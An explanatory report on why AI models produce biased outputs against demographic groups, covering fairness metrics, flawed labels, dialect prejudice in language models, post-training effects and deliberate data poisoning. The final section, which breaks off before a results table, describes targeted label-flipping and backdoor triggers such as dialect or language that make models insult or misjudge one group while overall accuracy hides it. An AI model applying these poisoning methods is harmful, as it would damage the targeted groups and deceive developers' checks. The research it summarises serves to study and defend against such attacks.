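# Why an AI model produces biased outputs against a demographic group: six possible causes and the response each calls for

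## What a biased output is and where it can arise

An AI system is biased against a demographic group when it gives members of that group worse results than it gives other people, and nothing in the task justifies the difference. Deciding whether a difference is justified requires judgement. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) argues that an output is biased only relative to a goal or standard that people have chosen. The system may be a classifier, which sorts cases into categories or scores them, or a large language model, which produces text in reply to text. Either way, much of its behaviour comes from training, in which a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

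Nearly all of the largest American companies use Workday's screening software, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The paper reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

Knowing that a model's outputs differ between groups is not enough to know how to fix it. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds pictures of women to the training data, and the detector improves. Her colleague tries the same fix on a model that rates women as less suitable for jobs, but adding women's records changes nothing. His labels were human assessors' ratings, a proxy (a stand-in) for the candidates' real qualifications,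 and the new records were labeled the same way.

### Measuring a gap

In this report, a gap is the measured difference in a model's outcomes or errors between two groups. There are several ways to compute it, and they can give conflicting results for the same model.

A hypothetical risk tool scores 100 defendants in group A and 100 in group B, and flags some as likely to reoffend. Later records show who reoffended. A table that compares the predictions with the outcomes is called a confusion matrix.

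| | A: flagged | A: not flagged | B: flagged | B: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 40 | 10 | 24 | 6 |
| Did not reoffend | 10 | 40 | 6 | 64 |

The simplest measure compares selection rates, the share of each group that gets the decision in question, here a flag:

Selection-rate gap = P(flagged | A) − P(flagged | B) = 50/100 − 30/100 = 20 points

Another looks only at people who did not reoffend and asks how many of them the tool flagged anyway:

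False-positive gap = P(flagged | A, did not reoffend) − P(flagged | B, did not reoffend) = 10/50 − 6/70 = 20% − 8.6% = 11.4 points

By both of these measures the tool is harsher on group A, but by two others it treats the groups equally. Of the 50 people flagged in group A, 40 reoffended, and of the 30 flagged in group B, 24 did. That is 80% in each case, so a flagged defendant is equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. The tool also misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, 20%.

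Better engineering will not remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an identity ties the quantities together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders missed), PPV the positive predictive value (the share of flags that prove right) and p the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends). For group A the right-hand side is 50/50 × 20/80 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B only the first term changes, to 30/70, and the result is 8.6%. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Lowering the cut-off for group B until the tool flagged 14 of its 70 non-reoffenders would raise its false positive rate to 20%, the same as group A's. If the lower cut-off also caught two more reoffenders, 26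 of the 40 flags in group B would be right, or 65%, compared with 80% in group A.

Journalists at ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, disagreed over whether the score was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk label as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company replied that its high-risk labels were about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found that recorded reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so both sides' figures could be correct.

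Which measure of bias matters depends on what happens to the person as a result of the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold, the same score has to mean the same thing in every group. In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers and found persistent confusion between uneven performance across groups and outputs that depend on group. Only uneven performance requires true outcomes to check. Some papers cited one problem as their motivation and then addressed the other.

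### The paired test

A paired test needs no record of outcomes. The tester runs an input twice, changing only the group signal, such as a name or a dialect. Economists have long tested employers this way with fictitious job applications. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen language models, giving each 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real American job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview.

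Paired gap = P(yes | White name) − P(yes | Black name) = (b − c)/N

N is the number of pairs, b the number in which only the White-named profile got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named one did. The gap is (b − c)/N, since pairs in which both profiles got the same answer cancel out. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953, c was 443 and N was 24,024, which gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test, the usual check against chance, computes (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), which is about 186 here. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty. The thirteen later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

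A paired test can show no difference even when a tool has large gaps of other kinds. Suppose the risk tool above uses only the number of previous convictions. Changing the race on a file would not change any score, but the 20-point gap in selection rates would remain.

The result of a bias test also depends on how the tester signals the user's group. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced little or no average difference between Black and white users. Dialect and explicit labels often produced a difference, and in legal advice from GPT-5.2 its direction depended on the signal.

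The setting of a test matters as much. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started from CV tests in which models showed almost no gap. They then added a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A paired test that finds no gap therefore rules out bias only for the signal and setting tested.

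### False alarms

Some gaps have no cause in the model at all, and an investigator should rule these out before looking further.

Small samples are the most common source of spurious differences between groups. In a group of ten people, one changed decision moves a rate by ten percentage points, and *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) shows that standard performance measures jump about this way as samples grow. Averaging over many groups does not help. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved that the observed variance between groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the sampling noise, so the usual summaries exaggerate the differences. They simulated a model that performed equally well for 100 groups of 50 people each. In all 1,000 runs, the ordinary 95% intervals for the differences between groups excluded the correct value, zero. On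 real census data, the rate of correct positive predictions appeared to differ by race and by age, but after they applied their correction, the results were consistent with no difference.

Making many comparisons causes a similar problem. Someone who makes 36 independent comparisons on a model with no gaps, at the usual 5% significance level, has an 84% chance of at least one "significant" finding. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In a side experiment, they also found an apparent penalty for Black names, but it shrank from 0.32 to 0.01 once they made sure that both groups had the same applications.

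Apparent bias can also come from the scorer. Auditors often have a second language model judge whether a text is biased, and *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) warns that such a judge may carry biases from its own training. Harmless changes in spelling and punctuation can also affect its verdicts. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, slang spellings and broken punctuation to 3,822 texts without altering their meaning. Verdicts changed from neutral to biased far more often than from biased to neutral, up to 120 times as often with the most fragile judge, though with more robust judges the two kinds of change were close to balanced. If one group's texts contain more informal spelling than another's, a fragile judge could produce a gap between the groups on its own.

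Finally, the measure may not suit the question. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with identical work history, education and skills. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The jobs suggested for men tilted only slightly more towards management. Written recommendations used warmer and less forceful adjectives for women, but most of that difference followed descriptive words that the researchers had put into the two versions. Those words also accounted for part of the salary gap. An auditor who looked only at the suggested jobs would have reported almost no difference between men and women.

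### From data to answer

A gap that remains after these checks arose at some step in producing the model's answer. People collect data, annotators or existing records supply the labels, and developers train a model on the labeled data. They may then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller dataset. Engineers connect it to other software, such as a search tool or a filter. For a language model, software called a prompt pipeline combines the user's request, standing instructions and any retrieved documents into the full text the model reads. The model then computes an answer. Suresh and Guttag stress that these steps form a loop, because decisions made with a model change the world from which the next data come.

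Six causes enter at different points:

- Training-data bias enters at collection and labelling, when ordinary data leave a group out, label its members wrongly or describe them unfavourably.
- Data poisoning enters wherever training examples do, when someone deliberately alters them to change what the model learns.
- Distribution shift appears in use, when the people or conditions the model serves differ from those in its training data.
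- A feedback loop closes at fine-tuning, when developers train the model on data that its own earlier outputs have influenced.
- Component interaction appears at assembly, when parts that show no gap separately produce one together.
- Added prompt text acts last, when the pipeline inserts an instruction or document that changes the answers for one group.

Training-data bias, poisoning and feedback loops bias a model's outputs by changing its weights. Distribution shift, component interaction and added prompt text can bias outputs without changing the weights, so retraining the model may not help in those cases.

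### What counts as a cause

Suppose a language model that screens CVs recommends interviews for 40% of them under one set of names and 30% of the same CVs under another. On 1,000 CVs, that makes 400 recommendations against 300. If 130 CVs are recommended only under the favoured names and 30 only under the others, McNemar's test statistic is about 61, far larger than chance would be likely to produce. The ten-point gap is large compared with what Gao and colleagues measured, but Karvonen and Marks found slightly larger gaps.

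A cause of this gap is something which, if changed alone, would change the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys the family of theories behind this idea, which treat causes as means of changing their effects. A falling barometer goes with storms, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain, so the needle is not a cause. The change has to be "surgical", meaning that it alters one factor and reaches the effect only through that factor. An engineer who deletes an instruction from the screener's prompt and updates the model on the same afternoon learns little about how either change affected the gap.

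Causes in this sense can combine. If deleting the instruction cuts the gap from ten points to four, the instruction is one cause and something else causes the remaining four points. Alternatively, the instruction may produce the gap only because of associations the model learned in training. Then either deleting the instruction or retraining the model on better data would close the whole gap. The instruction and the learned associations are both causes of all ten points, so the gap can't be divided between them.

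The cause is harder to identify when the instruction and the training would each produce the bias alone. Deleting the instruction without retraining the model, or retraining it without deleting the instruction, still leaves a ten-point gap, so neither appears to be a cause until someone does both.

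## Bias learned from ordinary training data

A model can learn to treat groups differently without an attacker or a fault in its code, because training fits the model to its examples and it reproduces any skew in them. The skew may lie in who appears in the data, how people labelled them, what the label measures, or the associations with a group that recur across large amounts of text. Developers of language models also train them afterwards on people's preferences between answers, which can add or reverse a bias.

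### Too few examples of a group

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so errors on a small group add little to the total. Suppose a model uses a single cut-off on a test score, and 95% of its training examples come from group A. A cut-off of 50 misclassifies 2% of group A and 20% of group B, while a cut-off of 40 misclassifies 12% of A and 2% of B. The average error is 2.9% at 50 and 11.5% at 40, so training settles on 50 despite the higher error rate for B. If the groups were equally represented, the averages would be 11% and 7%, and training would settle on 40. A more flexible model could learn a separate cut-off for each group, but only if it had enough examples from B to locate that group's cut-off.

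Speech recognition is the usual example. Its models learn from millions of audio samples. *AI can't hear everyone equally* (Axios, 2025) reported that the major systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. These errors carry over into whatever uses the transcript, such as a scored job interview or a patient's chart.

It can be hard to show that a shortage of examples caused a bias. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) examined British tools that transcribe speech and then classify it for signs of cognitive decline. The transcripts were about equally accurate for monolingual and multilingual speakers, but the classifiers wrongly flagged healthy multilingual speakers more often. They also more often rated people with a South Yorkshire accent as severely impaired. Training the transcription model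 on more audio would therefore not fix the problem. The classifiers may have learned from too few multilingual speakers, or they may have relied on features such as fluency, which can mean something different in a second language.

### Labels that record earlier decisions

Many training labels record people's past decisions. Suppose 100 job applicants from group A and 100 from group B were equally well qualified, but past assessors accepted 60 from group A and only 30 from group B. A model that fits these labels perfectly will reproduce those decisions, including the rejection of 30 people in group B whom the assessors should have accepted. Deleting the group column will not prevent this if other details, such as postcode or school, reveal an applicant's group.

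Hiring models often learn from employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, and policing models often learn from recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look. A model that learns the mistakes in these records will still seem accurate when tested against the same kind of record, because the test data contain the same mistakes.

Some hiring tools now in use show the kind of gaps that such labels would produce. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) followed 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, all screened by one vendor's software. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, which flags a position if the tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. Among Black applicants, 26% had applied to at least one position that failed the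 test for their group, as had 15% of Asian applicants. The adverse impact disappeared when the researchers pooled all the positions, because jobs where the tool favoured a group offset jobs where it disfavoured that group. Differences in selection rates alone do not show whether the labels, the applicants' records or something else caused them.

### A proxy label: cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a biased label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra nursing support and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to one tool's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict, and data on the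 patients' later health. Outside auditors rarely get all of this information.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of risk forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

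The tool did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, as a proxy for medical need, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to the relationship between Black patients and their doctors. They cited a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, in which patients took up more preventive care if their doctor was also Black.

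Predicting cost well made the score unfair, as a simple example shows. Suppose spending is c = k × h, where h is a patient's need and k is 1 for one group and 0.8 for the other, because the second group gets less care for the same illness. A perfect predictor of c gives two patients the same score when their costs match. If a patient from each group will cost 8 units, the first has a need of 8 and the second a need of 10. The second patient is 25% sicker at the same score, and better cost prediction cannot change that.

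Obermeyer and colleagues then changed only the label, which is close to the "surgical" change that identifies a cause. They trained three new models the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
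|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the forecast of spending less accurate. A separate simulation removed the original tool's racial gap in health at a given score by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which a real model can only predict.

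The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, and left the inputs and training process unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

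The two simplest tests from the previous section would have missed the problem. A paired test that changed only the patient's race would have found no difference, because race was not an input to the tool. A comparison of selection rates would have suggested that the tool favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those put forward. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared patients with the same score on a measure of health separate from the label.

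### Associations in text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in large collections of text, much of it from the web. If writers tend to use certain words near a group's name or dialect, the model learns without human labeling to give those words a higher probability there.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether dialect alone could bias a model's output. They adapted a method from 1960s sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the same content spoken in different accents. Their material included 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. They placed each version in a sentence such as "A person who says ... tends to be", without mentioning race, and compared the probability that the model gave to next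 words like "lazy" or "intelligent". The twelve models they tested ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and are all now several generations old.

The adjectives the models associated most strongly with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in surveys since 1933. For GPT-4 they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, GPT-4's top five adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. Given only a defendant's words, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

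In further tests, Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against non-standard English did not explain the results. A single dialect feature, such as "finna" for "going to", was enough to trigger the stereotypes, and texts with more such features had a stronger effect. They attributed the stereotypes to web text, including parodies of Black speech, and argued that developers filter out open racism because they recognise it but leave the subtler kind in place. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by training a model without the suspect text.

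Newer models also show dialect bias. In a 2026 study, Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University gave ten models with publicly downloadable weights 260 sets of sentences with matched meanings and had them judge each speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Earlier comparisons of standard and African American English could not separate a reaction to race from a reaction to low prestige, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), so the study added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Across more than half a million scored judgements, the models linked different varieties of English to different stereotypes.

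In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026), Abdullah says that covert dialect bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words, and that ordinary tests of the model's finished text will not catch it. That may be too strong as a general rule, because Tonneau and colleagues looked only at answers and often found that they differed by dialect.

Models that take speech directly can react to accent as well as wording. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much such models' answers varied with the speaker's accent, and found the largest differences in open-ended advice and the smallest in reviews of job candidates. The pattern held on a second set of recordings with different accents and sentences, and the models ranked in much the same order from most to least biased. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found weaker results. When the researchers pooled the models, no accent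 ranked significantly above or below mainstream American English. Individual models differed, however. One model's answers were 0.59 points more helpful to speakers with a southern British accent than to those with an eastern European one, while the spread for another model was 0.14. The models were almost equally polite to everyone, so a test for rudeness would have missed the difference in helpfulness.

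### Preferences added after the first training

After a language model has learned from text, developers put it through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits those choices:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

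Suppose people comparing a gentle reply with a stern one choose the gentle reply 60% of the time when the user is a woman and 50% of the time when the user is a man. A reward model trained on these comparisons will score the gentle reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, for women, and will score the two replies equally for men. Further training pushes the assistant towards higher-scoring replies, so a mild and perhaps unnoticed preference among the raters becomes a regular difference in how the assistant answers women and men.

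Training on human feedback can counteract bias learned from web text. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models linked to African Americans when naming the group rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For words linked to African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. The raters had presumably seen and marked down open insults but had no reason to look for the dialect effect. The models may have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that the feedback caused the change.

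Post-training may also overcorrect for bias. An earlier University of Washington test found that three language models ranking CVs favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. In more recent tests, Gao and colleagues found that later models either were neutral or favoured Black names, and two studies from 2026 found models biased against men.

The larger of these, *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026), introduced a test called GAMA-Bench. It has 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to bad behaviour, such as spending a partner's money or taking credit for a colleague's work, and asks for an opinion. Language models drafted the scenarios with placeholders for the people involved, and other models checked them for hints of gender. The researchers then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to make two versions of each. They ran the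 pairs on ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and used Gemini 3 Pro to score all the replies.

In conflicts between partners, replies to men placed the full blame on the user more often than replies to women did, by an average of 23 percentage points across the models, and contained about three more punitive words. Replies to women gave more space to empathy. GPT-5.4 placed full blame on 90.2% of men and 67.9% of women. But these scenarios swap the partner's gender along with the user's, so the models may have been reacting to a female victim as much as to a male offender. In the public disputes, only the user's gender changes, and the average gap in full blame was about 6 points, with a gap of 2.6 points for GPT-5.4. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers changed the scoring model, and three human annotators mostly agreed with the scores.

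Si and colleagues looked for the origin of the gap by comparing versions of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, from before and after post-training. The later versions often used more punitive language towards men, while their language towards women stayed as sympathetic as before. This is some of the most direct evidence that post-training can widen a gap, though it comes from one family of models. Larger versions had larger gaps, and letting a model reason at length before answering did not reliably narrow them.

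In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) asked models from six families whether the conduct described in single sentences was fair. The models favoured sentences with non-binary subjects and judged those with male subjects more harshly. The researchers conjecture that the bias comes from both the training text and the later alignment stage.

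### Matching the repair to the fault

If the label is wrong, it should be changed, as the health-care manufacturer did. Finding a better measure takes someone who knows the field well, and the new measure may have its own faults. A count of chronic conditions, for instance, includes only diagnosed conditions, and people who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses. Some labels have no good substitute. For example, an employer knows how the people it hired performed but can only guess how rejected applicants would have done.

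Collecting more data helps when a group has too few examples. The Dig's *Howard University and Google Research Enhance A.I. Speech Recognition* describes a project that aims to increase the representation of Black American dialects in speech technology. More data doesn't help when the label is wrong, because the model only learns to predict the wrong target more accurately. The health-care tool's bias was clear in a sample of nearly 3.7 million people. More text may not remove a stereotype either. In tests by Hofmann and colleagues, larger models handled African American English better than smaller ones, but their outputs were more prejudiced against its speakers.

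A learning curve, which plots a model's performance against the number of training examples, can help developers decide whether to collect more data. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) built a metric for health-care data on this idea in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. If performance for one group is still improving as examples are added, more examples should help. If it has levelled off below the other group's, the problem is probably elsewhere. A curve that measures performance against a faulty label can look good for every group, as it would have with cost as the label.

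Reweighting keeps the existing data and makes some examples count more than others, so that group and label become independent. An example from group a with label y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(a)P(y)/P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of people who would have a given combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. Of the 200 job applicants above, 100 are in group A, 90 have positive labels, and 60 are in group A with a positive label. Each of those 60 gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.45)/0.30 = 0.75. Each of the 30 applicants in group B with a positive label gets (0.5 × 0.45)/0.15 = 1.5.

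| | Positive labels | Negative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 × 0.75 = 45 | 40 × 1.375 = 55 |
| Group B | 30 × 1.5 = 45 | 70 × 0.786 = 55 |

During training, the program multiplies each example's error by its weight. The weights give both groups an effective positive rate of 45%, so group membership alone no longer helps predict the label. Amsterdam used this method on a model for checking welfare applications.

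The formula does not correct individual labels. If assessors wrongly rejected 30 qualified people in group B, those people still count as negative examples, with a weight of 0.786 each, and the model still learns to reject applicants like them. Reweighting also assumes that the two groups ought to have equal rates. In the health-care case, that assumption would have done harm because Black patients were sicker on average. Making a high-cost label independent of race would have pushed their share of the programme down from 17.7% towards 11.9%, their share of the sample. Small groups are also a problem, because if group B had only three positive examples, the model would depend heavily on those three people.

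Language models have no single label column to correct, so developers can instead filter the text or retrain the model on examples and preferences chosen to counter the bias. Carolin Holtermann of the University of Hamburg, who co-led a study of bias against German dialects, told the broadcaster DW that developers can steer models away from such prejudice, which is harder to do with people. The GPT-3.5 result suggests that the people choosing the examples have to know which bias they are trying to remove. Raters who judge one answer at a time may never notice that the model treats men and women differently, so they would need to see matched pairs.

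Relying on human reviewers without changing the model tends to fix little. Doctors who saw the health-care scores enrolled a group that was 19.2% Black. Choosing randomly among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. In a newer experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. They showed little racial bias on their own, but largely followed a biased system's recommendations.

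### What this cause predicts

A bias learned from ordinary training data should appear in the first version of the model trained on those data. If an engineer runs today's test on an archived copy of that version and finds no gap, the original data cannot be the whole explanation. For a language model, the engineer needs to test the versions from both before and after post-training, since a gap that appears only in the later version points to the preference data.

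If the model's weights haven't changed, repeating the same test later should also show the same gap, apart from random variation in the generated text. A gap that appears suddenly without a new version of the model needs another explanation.

Finally, the bias should come from many sources, such as thousands of assessors' decisions or millions of web pages, each contributing a little. Removing any one of them should hardly change the gap, and tracing outputs back to training examples should not lead to a small cluster. Models that other companies trained on similar material should show a similar bias. The ten models in GAMA-Bench came from seven companies in two countries, and all ten were harsher on men in conflicts between partners. An attacker who altered the labels before the first training run could also cause an early, stable gap, but would have had to reach all seven companies to bias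 all ten models this way.

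## Training data altered on purpose

Someone can make a model treat a group worse without touching the model itself, by poisoning some of the data that developers will later train it on. The effect stays in the model's weights, whereas hostile text in a prompt stops working once someone removes it.

### What an attacker can change

The labels are the simplest target in a classifier's data. An attacker with access to a hospital's training file could mark sick patients as healthy in just one age group. Attackers without such access can add new examples. Language models learn from public web pages, which anyone can write, and from sample conversations that developers buy from outside suppliers. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) points out that these suppliers often rely on thousands of remote contractors with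 little supervision. A contractor can submit slanted answers and pass them off as a matter of style.

People paid to rate answers can also poison the ratings. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, describe earlier work in which reversing a few preference ratings made a model's answers much longer, while its other behaviour looked normal. In another attack they describe, someone who controls data collection withholds useful examples, which could leave a model with too few examples of one group.

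Poisoning aimed at a group can make the model perform worse for all or most of the group's members. Alternatively, the model may behave normally until its input contains a trigger, which is a word, style or other feature that activates the planted behaviour.

### Flipped labels for one group

An early demonstration of a general decline came from a radiology paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained models to find signs of pneumonia, using a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. In each experiment, they chose one group by sex, age or both and changed between 5% and 100% of its positive labels to "no finding". They left the other groups' labels and all the test labels unchanged.

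As the researchers flipped more labels, the models missed more pneumonia in the targeted group, while overall performance held steady. When they targeted women, the bias carried over to two outside collections, of 191,023 and 230,711 X-rays. They scored how quickly a group's miss rate diverged from the overall rate as they flipped more labels. The score for women was 3.91 on the original collection and 3.18 and 3.12 on the outside ones.

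Most, but not all, of the harm fell on the chosen group. Flipping labels for patients aged 60 to 80 also raised the miss rate for those aged 40 to 60. Flipping labels for female patients under 20 hurt male patients of the same age more than it hurt the intended targets, although these groups were small.

Overall performance can hide such an attack when the targeted group is small. Suppose a model misses 20% of pneumonia cases in every group, and poisoning raises that to 60% in a group that makes up 5% of the cases. The overall miss rate rises only to 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 22%. If the group made up half the cases, the overall rate would double to 40%, and a test on correct labels would reveal the problem. But Kulkarni and colleagues also poisoned the validation data, the examples that developers use to check a model during training, so a check against those labels would count the model's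 mistakes as correct.

The effect of flipping labels also depends on the share that the attacker flips. Say a patient's X-ray suggests an 80% chance of pneumonia. If the attacker has flipped a share r of the positive labels for the patient's group, a model that fits the data perfectly will report a chance of 0.8 × (1 − r). With a cut-off of 50%, flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the estimate to 60%, and the patient still gets a diagnosis. Flipping half lowers it to 40%, which is too low for a diagnosis.

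This kind of attack works only if the model can tell who belongs to the group. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) removed much of that ability from a system for predicting lung cancer. The system used embeddings, which are lists of 1,408 numbers that another model had produced to summarise each CT scan. The researchers trained a network to alter these numbers so that the patient's sex and age were harder to infer. A simple classifier could identify sex with 99.4% accuracy from the original embeddings but only 64.7% from the altered ones. Accuracy at predicting cancer within a year stayed at 98.6%.

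The researchers then flipped the cancer labels of one sex at a time. With the original embeddings, the gap between men and women in the share of cancers detected rose to nearly 1, the largest possible value, but with the rewritten embeddings it never exceeded 0.046.

A model can still miss cancers even when the gap between groups is small. In the example above, suppose half the patients are men, the attacker flips all the men's positive labels, and the model cannot tell men from women. It will report 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for everyone and miss all the cancers, with no gap between the sexes. Hiding the group from the model stops an attacker from singling it out, but the bad labels can still do harm.

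Attackers can also create a gap by adding records. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) compares a new attack of this type with two older ones, using data on German credit applicants, drug use and COMPAS, the American risk score. The new attack adds records in which gender determines the outcome. Chan and Tong proved that enough of these records will make one simple type of classifier decide by gender alone.

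In their main comparison, the researchers added as many poisoned records as there were real ones. For one standard model trained on the COMPAS data, the new attack widened the selection-rate gap between men and women by 77 percentage points, compared with 61 for the strongest older attack. But it also reduced accuracy by 28 points, compared with 13 for the older attack. Across all the models and datasets, the new attack reduced accuracy by 4 to 42 points. With that much poisoned data, most developers would notice a problem even if they never compared men with women.

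### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Much of the research on triggers uses rare words or strings that ordinary users would never type. An attacker who wants to harm a particular group can instead choose a trigger that occurs naturally in its members' writing, such as their dialect. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some attacks already use a concept found in natural data rather than an explicit trigger.

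Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, planted a bias against male actors in models that sort film reviews into positive and negative. They added a sentence praising a male actor to some of the training reviews and labelled those reviews negative. When they altered at least 3% of the reviews, many of the models rated every positive review containing the sentence as negative. Accuracy on ordinary reviews typically fell by less than two or three percentage points, even with 10% altered. At 5%, the two most modern models also reacted to synonyms that did not appear in the poisoned reviews, so blocking the original sentence would not have removed the bias.

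A language can serve as a trigger. In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to insult people who wrote in a chosen language and to answer everyone else normally. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the attack usually succeeded more than 90% of the time on the task it was built for, in each of 15 languages. The basic version succeeded only 37.61% of the time across six different tasks, so the researchers developed a stronger version that worked more broadly. They assumed that the attacker is the company supplying the model.

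Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned two small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, on ordinary instructions mixed with a few poisoned examples. Each poisoned example paired a prompt in African American English with a toxic reply based on a stereotype. The researchers then gave the models matching prompts in African American and standard American English and scored the replies with an automatic toxicity detector. Higher scores in the table mean more toxic replies.

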